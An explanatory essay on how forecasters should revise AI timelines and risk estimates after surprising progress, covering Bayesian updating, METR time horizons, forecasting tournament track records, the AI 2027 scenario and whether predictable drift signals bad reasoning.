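# How Surprising AI Progress Should Change Timelines and Risk Estimates

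## Forecasts, surprises and updates

Researchers, artificial intelligence (AI) companies, governments and professional forecasters estimate when AI systems will be able to do certain kinds of work and how likely those systems are to cause great harm. They revise these forecasts as new systems appear. Some systems have arrived well before forecasters expected, and each time, forecasters have to decide how much to revise their estimates.

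Suppose a forecaster has predicted the dates of four AI milestones, and AI reached all four sooner than predicted. A fifth result now comes in early too. The forecaster can revise only by as much as the fifth result justifies on its own, or revise further because a method that has erred four times in one direction will probably err that way again. The right choice depends largely on what the forecaster did after the earlier misses. If the method hasn't changed, the fault that caused them is still there, and a revision sized to the newest result won't remove it. If the forecaster corrected the method each time, the forecast already reflects the four misses, and revising further because of them counts them twice. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported a similar miss in Planned Obsolescence (2026), where she judged her own forecast much too conservative less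 than two months after making it.

### Timelines

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. People mostly quote its median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not, but the median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, gives for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its most likely single year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, a far wider range than the 2029 to 2031 window a reader might infer from the median alone.

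Ord's own distribution is even wider. His milestone is AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong, and able to double the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In a later interview with Wiblin, he kept the 2038 median and still would not rule out arrival within nine months.

These distributions are skewed to the right, rising steeply near the present and then trailing off over a long range of later dates. This is partly because computing power and the supply of human researchers are expected to grow more slowly in later years, according to a discussion at the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. If the early dates pass without the forecast AI, the remaining progress would be spread over many more years.

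Two forecasters can share a median date but disagree about how likely much earlier or later dates are. Suppose both give 2036 as their median for an AI milestone. The narrow forecaster puts 5% on arrival before 2030 and 5% on arrival after 2045, while the broad forecaster puts 25% on each. If a minister asks for a date, both give the same answer, but if the minister asks whether to be ready by 2030, their probabilities differ by a factor of five. If AI reaches the milestone in 2029, the narrow forecaster has reason to doubt the whole model behind the forecast, while the broad forecaster has less reason to because they gave arrival before 2030 a 25% chance.

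The milestone in a forecast matters as much as the date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, which is a lower bar than beating top experts at nearly everything.

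Some published medians also carry a condition that readers drop. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of experts considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put 80% on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists. Supposing that this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. So 2050 is not the year by which they think AGI as likely as not. Half of 80% is 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, and a straight line between the 2050 and 2065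 figures puts that at about 2057. (Multiplying medians from two separate questions is rough work, but it shows the size of the gap.)

### Risk estimates

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim at a given time. A risk estimate is a credence that AI will cause a stated catastrophe by a stated date. Without both details, two people who say "20%" may have different events in mind. For example, an essay on the Longterm Wiki distinguishes between human extinction and AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, possibly without killing anyone. It also distinguishes between dying from AI and dying a little later from something else in a world that AI has sped up.

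Most risk estimates have a conditional risk inside them: the credence in catastrophe given that advanced AI arrives, or arrives at a given date. Leaving aside harm from weaker systems, the relation is

P(catastrophe by 2040) = P(advanced AI by 2040) × P(catastrophe by 2040, given advanced AI by 2040).

Someone who puts the chance of advanced AI arriving by 2040 at 50%, and the risk if it does at 10%, has an overall risk estimate of 5%. If their timeline shortens and they raise the chance of arrival by 2040 to 70%, the overall estimate rises to 7%, even though they haven't changed their mind about how dangerous advanced AI is. Whether the 10% should also change if AI arrives sooner is a separate question.

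Forecasters can also make conditional predictions about scenarios they do not expect. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, predicted the social effects of AI under several hypothetical scenarios. Such predictions become pressing when a condition is met earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters about human-caused epidemics, and reported that recent AI capabilities could raise the risk two to five times. AI had crossed a critical threshold in early 2025 that most of the experts had not expected it to cross before 2030. Forecasters who have already estimated the risk that would follow from crossing a threshold can largely rely on that estimate once AI crosses it.

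### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule fixes how far a credence should move on new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster has a 20% credence, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will automate AI research by 2030. A new model does unusually well, and the forecaster thinks this result had a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 4 and the credence rises to 33%.

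The ratio doubles the odds, not the probability. A forecaster who started at 2% would end just under 4%, and one who started at 80% would end at 89%. So two people can interpret the same result in the same way, apply the rule correctly, and still disagree widely because their starting estimates were far apart.

Evidence also accumulates quickly. Two more results with a ratio of 2 would raise the forecaster's probability from 33% to 50% and then to 67%. This holds only if each ratio is calculated given the earlier results. Three tests of the same model on similar tasks provide largely the same evidence, so a forecaster who doubles the odds after each test counts much of that evidence three times.

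### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Much of the evidence on the pace of AI comes from two measures. One is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates it by giving models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, fitting a curve of success against the time a human expert needs, and finding where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, not to how long the AI works alone. Because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, a model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every two-hour office job.

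By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for those tasks to measure well, and METR marked any value above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements that November. The update used far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

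The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, giving more credit for success on the harder ones. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences and slopes are meaningful. It refits every score whenever new results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

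The two measures overlap. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a jump on both is not two independent pieces of evidence.

### Surprise

A surprise is an outcome to which the forecaster's own earlier distribution gave low probability. Writing that distribution down in advance makes it easier to check where the outcome fell. In March 2026, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano placed the world at around the 90th percentile of the AI timelines he had held in 2021, meaning that he had then given progress at least this fast about a one in ten chance. Wiblin quotes him in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review of that year's evidence up to July.

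Progress can be impressive without being surprising. Wiblin calls it impressive that AI doubled the length of the tasks it could complete every four months, but he had expected that rate, so he did not shorten his timeline for it. He did shorten it for useful AI agents, which came about a year before he would have guessed. Someone who had expected the agents but not the doubling should have shortened their timeline for the doubling instead.

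The same news can surprise one reader and not another. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi's commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Zvi was not surprised, but he still made what he calls "minor updates" towards faster progress.

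A small update is the right response to expected news. The forecaster who gives a 20% chance that AI research will be automated by 2030, for example, now thinks the next model has a 96% chance of keeping to the trend if that claim is true and a 76% chance if it is false, or 80% overall. If the model keeps to the trend, the forecaster's credence in the claim rises to 24%, and if it falls short, the credence drops to 4%. Expected evidence changes the credence only a little because its absence would have changed it a lot, and over many forecasts the two balance. The credence would stay at exactly 20% only if the forecaster had been certain of the result, or had thought the result equally likely whether the claim was true or false.

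### Five readings of a fast result

After a surprise, the forecaster still has to find out what was wrong with the earlier picture. The error may be in the measurement. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026 that had affected its time horizons, and the trend changed slightly when METR revised its set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that time-horizon charts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks an AI can finish. To the extent that he is right, a high reading on the chart is weak evidence about the milestones people care about.

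The result may also be due to chance. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a range that wide, a high estimate could be followed by a lower one without any change in the pace of progress.

A third possibility is a one-off jump. Claude Mythos, a much larger Anthropic model, delivered roughly six months of progress in three. In July, Wiblin thought its size might explain the whole jump, since progress over the next two months seemed to return to the old rate, though he acknowledged that he had only two data points. A jump like this brings a milestone forward by a fixed amount.

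If instead the trend has become faster, the gain keeps growing, and distant milestones move more than near ones. Zvi argues that Mythos no longer looks like a one-time step once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, which METR could see and Wiblin could not. METR is less sure of its finding, because its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and because the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. A faster trend also might not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January figures, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

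Finally, the forecaster may have misjudged how one ability relates to another. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* he estimated that it was around 20 times as long, possibly well over 100. A forecaster can make this mistake even after estimating the speed of progress correctly, and changing the growth rate would not fix it.

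## How AI forecasts have missed, and in which direction

Since 2021, people who forecast AI benchmark scores have mostly predicted too little progress. Outside benchmarks, forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Forecasters greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. But some also expected robots, driverless cars and everyday AI assistants sooner than they came, and one detailed scenario of very fast progress has so far been too fast.

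### Benchmark forecasts that were too slow

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted how well AI would do by June 2022 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected 57% on MMLU and about 13% on MATH, but the best models scored 68% and 50%. A year later Steinhardt made his own forecasts for July 2023 and did much better. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his distribution, a little above what he expected, and the MATH result fell at the 41st, a little below.

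From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics for the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute scored the 38 questions that could be answered by mid-2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters assigned to four AI results. The third result is on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

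| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' average forecast of 24.6% was a modest miss, since events with a 25% chance happen one time in four. The superforecasters' average of 9.7% was a much worse miss. AI beat both groups' expectations all four times, but the results all depended on advances in the same language models, so they count for much less than four independent errors.

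Superforecasters in the same tournament expected too much of climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. So a general habit of expecting too little from technology can't explain their AI errors. The experts were more optimistic in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, where they predicted $3.50 a kilogram and 0.60 million tonnes.

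*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, the institute asked them to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

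That was four years of expected progress almost at once, but the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. According to a note under the institute's article, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems that at least one model could solve from three to five.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The best published figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The panel's forecasts amounted to little more than one doubling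 in eight months. A doubling every four months, the rate Wiblin had expected, would have given about six hours.

AI also became good at forecasting sooner than some people expected. *How well can large language models predict the future* quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one to two. The institute has since announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its own benchmark, so Cowen appears to have been right, at least on that benchmark.

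### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website on AI progress, asked its X followers and newsletter readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents were far from typical, according to Epoch AI's analysis. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

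| Question | Value shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
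| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch judged the benchmark forecasts mostly accurate, with Cybench as the one clear miss. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on an outcome of 66.3%, but the corrected outcome is 72.6%, which doubles the gap between forecast and outcome. Respondents forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified.

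The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a reported score of 24%. AI Digest noted in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) that this score already exceeded the median year-ahead forecast of people who had answered before the announcement. The combined median reached 40% only because later respondents, who had seen o3's score, gave much higher forecasts.

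Out-of-date starting values contributed to two of the largest misses. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. The starting figure for revenue relied on what OpenAI was earning in August 2024, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The right figure would have helped only a little, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew about 4.8 times.

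AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median respondent put the chance of a rise from low to medium at 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI reported both. For help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the median was 30% for a rise from medium to high. Epoch counts this as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original definition. But after OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, AI Digest expected to leave the question unresolved. Even if the answer is yes, one event can't show that a 30% forecast was wrong.

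### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025. In it, an AI company automates its programming and then its research, and AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and estimated that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, progress that the scenario fits into one year would take about a year and a half.

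That figure depends heavily on how the two authors averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and they didn't want these to dominate, so they averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Without grouping by category, the mean of the 15 predictions is 75% and the median is 84%.

In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, and the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then put it at 70% to 90%. The higher figure does not necessarily mean that AI caught up with the scenario, because the project had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the comparison. The project's largest error was on how prominent AI would be to the public, since the survey it had chosen to measure this showed no change. It also found no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario predicted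 would happen by mid-2026. The scenario's predictions about coding automation in early 2026 were much more accurate.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts, including AI 2027. He points out that the scenario shows what its authors thought was the most likely course, which is earlier than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected reality to fall behind the scenario more often than not, so progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is weaker evidence against their forecasts than it first appears. They underestimated revenue. The scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

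### Revenue, adoption and everyday use

In an older tournament, benchmark forecasts erred in one direction and other forecasts in the opposite one. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament's questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Across all 69, outcomes were spread evenly from the lowest percentiles of the forecast distributions to the highest, as expected when forecasters lean neither way.

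The forecasts were balanced overall because their errors cancelled out. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, by an amount that chance could explain. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far off, with more outcomes below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Prieto doubts that some of the questions measured AI progress at all, since several concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, or very soon after.

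Expert surveys on concrete tasks divide in a similar way. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the answers after ChatGPT appeared and concluded that they were about right overall. But Planned Obsolescence notes that progress was slower than the scientists expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, and the experts did worse. They expected AI to take years to be able to write an essay for a high-school history class, but it could do so within months.

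Driverless cars are the best-known case of a technology arriving later than forecast. In 2016 Ford announced a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing services by 2021, but it missed that date. Everyday assistants have also been late. Some forecasters expected an off-the-shelf agent that books flights and restaurant tables before AI could do programming tasks of an hour or more, but the programming came first. Lifland and Kokotajlo were more cautious. Their scenario has such assistants struggling to find widespread use in 2025, and they later judged that prediction correct.

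AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone predicted. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it passed $100 billion in July. Workers have also used AI more than most forecasters expected, for 5.7% of their tasks by the end of 2025 rather than 4%. But most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

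AI can earn high revenue and still have modest economic effects if it is very useful for some work and much less useful for the rest. Evidence from AI research, where its usefulness matters most to timelines, shows weaker performance than the benchmarks do. Naam calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons that others have inferred from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and the task lengths in AI 2027 are more than 100 times as long.

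Part of this gap comes from a difference in units, since a specialist in the field might need only a tenth of the time that METR's generally skilled programmers take. Kokotajlo and his co-authors used METR's scale and acknowledged that real work might lag well behind it. Their benchmark forecast could therefore be close to correct, but a reader who took it as a forecast of ordinary research work would still be wrong by a large factor. Nobody outside the companies could have checked this earlier, because OpenAI first published detailed figures in September 2026. Epoch suspects that a shortage of data also explains why AI Digest's respondents did worse on real-world effects than on benchmarks, where they had past scores to extrapolate.

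### Which forecasters came closest

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. He thinks the leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. In his view, it would have worked well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. Todd has some stake in this result, because he published an article in March 2025 that gave AGI by 2030 a significant chance, and he chose which forecasts to compare. But he also reports that his own forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. As a LEAP panellist in 2025, he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

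He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one, and the new rate held. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady, a low score tends to multiply rather than grow by a fixed number of points, so going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise as a gain of two points will expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

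The widest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 published AI researchers, and their median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. (The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize.) Todd's own estimate had been a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems. Mathematicians have not formally validated it, and doing so could take several years, but Todd counts hundreds of other open problems that AI had solved by October.

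People who expected AGI soon did not forecast the next year more accurately. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest. They were slightly less accurate overall, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The 2022 tournament found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts over all 38 questions, and no link between accuracy and participants' views on existential risk. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes much of the rule's success to the large share of questions about slow-moving quantities, so the result supports using the rule for AI less strongly than for the tournament's questions as a whole.

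### How selection distorts the record

Researchers build benchmarks out of tasks that current models fail. When MATH came out in January 2021, the best model scored about 7%, and its creators warned that larger models alone would not bring substantial progress. Companies then work on the benchmarks that people watch. Epoch notes that some AI developers are specifically assigned to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. Once models approach the maximum score, forecasters move to a harder test. Forecasting questions therefore mostly cover tasks that many engineers are trying to solve, in the years when scores rise fastest.

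The forecasters knew which benchmark they were predicting and could have allowed for all of this, but it still limits what we can infer from their errors. If they underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath, they may well underestimate progress on the next benchmark, but that doesn't mean they underestimate how soon AI will run a laboratory or a household. Forecasting questions also need clear answers, so they leave out much of the messy work that Naam finds missing from benchmarks.

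Forecasts of dates have a further problem, because milestones that arrive early get scored first. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster in 2022 lists 50 milestones, each with a median date of 2035 and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. About ten should arrive by then. Anyone who looks only at milestones with known dates will find that all ten forecasts were too slow, while the other 40 milestones can't be late until 2035 has passed. This bias could affect the 2054 forecast for mathematics and the forecast for the Olympiad gold medal, since the tournament's participants were predicting the year in which AI would win one. It doesn't affect the LEAP forecasts for the end of 2026 or Steinhardt's contests, because a score on a fixed date can be higher or lower than forecast.

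Later accounts of forecasts can slant the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents Steinhardt's 2023 results as a case where forecasters "again underestimated progress", citing outcomes at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. But one outcome was slightly below his median and the other slightly above, so his forecasts were about right.

A different choice of forecasts can reverse the direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website with no named authors, tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 predictions, and four had failed because they were too fast: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Bold claims attract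 attention, so a list of the loudest predictions will include many that were too fast. The one settled prediction that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

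## When a rational forecaster can expect to move one way

A forecaster can reason well and still show drift, a run of revisions in the same direction, such as shortening a timeline after each major AI release. Critics treat drift as proof of bad reasoning because they think that if you could have guessed which way your next revision would go, you should have made it already. Probability theory does limit the revisions a forecaster can expect to make, but less strictly than these critics assume.

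### Conservation of expected evidence

Let H be the claim that AI will automate AI research by 2030, and let E be some evidence that may or may not turn up. H is true either together with E or without it, so the law of total probability gives

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

A forecaster who sees E moves to P(H given E), and one who learns that E is absent moves to P(H given not E). The right-hand side of the second line is therefore the average of these two credences, each weighted by the chance of reaching it, and it equals the forecaster's current credence. This is called conservation of expected evidence. For example, the forecaster in the first section started at 20%, with an 80% chance of rising to 24% and a 20% chance of falling to 4%, and the average is 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% = 20%.

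If E favours H, the same line can be rearranged as

P(E) × (rise if E appears) = P(not E) × (fall if E does not appear).

So if a rise is nine times as likely as a fall, the fall has to be nine times as large.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named the rule "conservation of expected evidence" in a 2007 blog post aimed at people who count every possible outcome as support for their theory. The mathematics is much older and is also known as the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations (LessWrong, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*).

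Philosophers had been arguing about a closely related principle, called reflection. It holds that your credence in H now, conditional on your future credence in H being 70%, should be 70%, and likewise for any other figure. Averaging over all the credences you might later hold gives the same rule. Van Fraassen (1995) defended the principle against critics whose examples mostly resembled the case of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Elga's (2007) *Reflection and Disagreement* treats a person's future self as an adviser and amends the principle for cases where the future self has lost information.

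The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an everyday example of these exceptions, in which someone afraid of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise it now, because the later estimate will come from fear. A forecaster who tends to get carried away at product launches has the same reason to discount the revision they expect to make at the next one. On AI, though, Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more. If he meets a very advanced system, he will count his reaction as evidence whether he finds the system more or less frightening than he expected.

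### The case for updating all the way

In April 2022, forecasters on Metaculus shortened their timeline for a weak form of AGI by about five years. Yudkowsky said the news behind the change hadn't moved him at all. He complained that a good reasoner spends life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He thought a sane person would jump ahead years earlier and then follow "a random epistemic walk", with the next step as likely to go up as down. He also wondered whether the forecasters would do better to predict what their own forecast would be in three years.

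The argument is based on an analogy with financial markets. If traders know a share will probably be worth more next month, they buy it now, and the price rises until they no longer expect a gain. Likewise, a forecaster who expects to hold a higher credence later should adopt it now. Carlsmith traces the popular version of this advice, "just update all the way, bro", to a tweet by Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture.

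Yudkowsky's complaint also implied that he had been ahead of the crowd. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* objects that he had never published a distribution that anyone could score against the crowd's. Without one, nobody can tell whether he foresaw the crowd's revision or just held a more extreme view that the crowd happened to move towards.

### Many small rises and a rare large fall

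The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis answers in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that the rule fixes only the average of a forecaster's future credences. A forecaster can expect many small moves one way if a rare large move the other way would offset them. In an extreme case from Carlsmith, someone is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. Their credence has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99 points, so they can be almost sure of the direction and still have no reason to change their credence before reading it.

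Lewis's own example is the French presidential election of 2022. In January the Metaculus crowd gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. Suppose the next piece of news would raise a forecaster's credence to 63% if it favoured Macron and lower it to 54% if it didn't. For these to average 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad:

2/3 × 63% + 1/3 × 54% = 60%.

Good news is more likely than bad because the forecaster thinks Macron will probably win, and a candidate who is going to win usually gets more good news before the election. With these numbers, a piece of news favours Macron 70% of the time if he is going to win and about 62% if he is going to lose. The forecaster expected good news but wasn't certain of it, so getting it still justifies slightly raising the estimate that he will win.

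Over several pieces of news, this can look a lot like sluggishness. Suppose four pieces arrive, each with the same chances of favouring Macron and all independent given the final result. About one time in five, all four will favour him, and a forecaster who makes no mistakes will raise their credence four times in a row, from 60% to 63%, 66%, 69% and 71%. If each move were equally likely to be up or down, as in Yudkowsky's random walk, four straight rises would happen one time in 16.

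Lewis concludes that drift is a very unreliable sign of irrationality, but it can still be weak evidence of it. Suppose that forecasters who react too slowly would show four straight rises 40% of the time, compared with 20% for sound forecasters. The likelihood ratio would then be 2, and an observer who had thought this forecaster equally likely to be slow or sound should now put the probability of slow at 67%. That is well short of the certainty in Yudkowsky's complaint.

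Lewis is just as critical of people who see the crowd moving towards them and conclude that they are better forecasters. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd says 90% on ten questions, one person says 99% on all of them, and nine of the events happen. On those nine questions the crowd climbs towards the bold forecaster, who seems to have been right early each time. But the bold forecaster's error on the tenth question is large enough to make their overall Brier score (a measure of squared error on which lower is better) 0.196, worse than the crowd's 0.180. A person who has always expected faster AI progress than the crowd could likewise seem to be the better forecaster for years before the tenth question resolves.

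### Quiet years

Forecasters see drift most often on questions with a deadline, when the event could happen at any time. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, provided it hasn't happened already. The chance that it happens within ten years is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%.

Suppose an event that hasn't happened yet has a 10% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10 = 65.1%. After one year without the event, nine years remain, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9^9 = 61.3%. After five such years it is 41%, and after nine it is 10%. The forecaster knew from the start that the first year would probably lower their credence, but had no reason to lower it early, because there was also a 10% chance that the event would happen and raise it to 100%. The expected credence after one year was 0.9 × 61.3% + 0.1 × 100% = 65.1%, the same as the starting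 credence.

Lewis points out that the same effect occurs in financial markets, where options lose value as they near expiry even when traders price them correctly. So the market analogy doesn't show that prices or credences should never move in a predictable direction.

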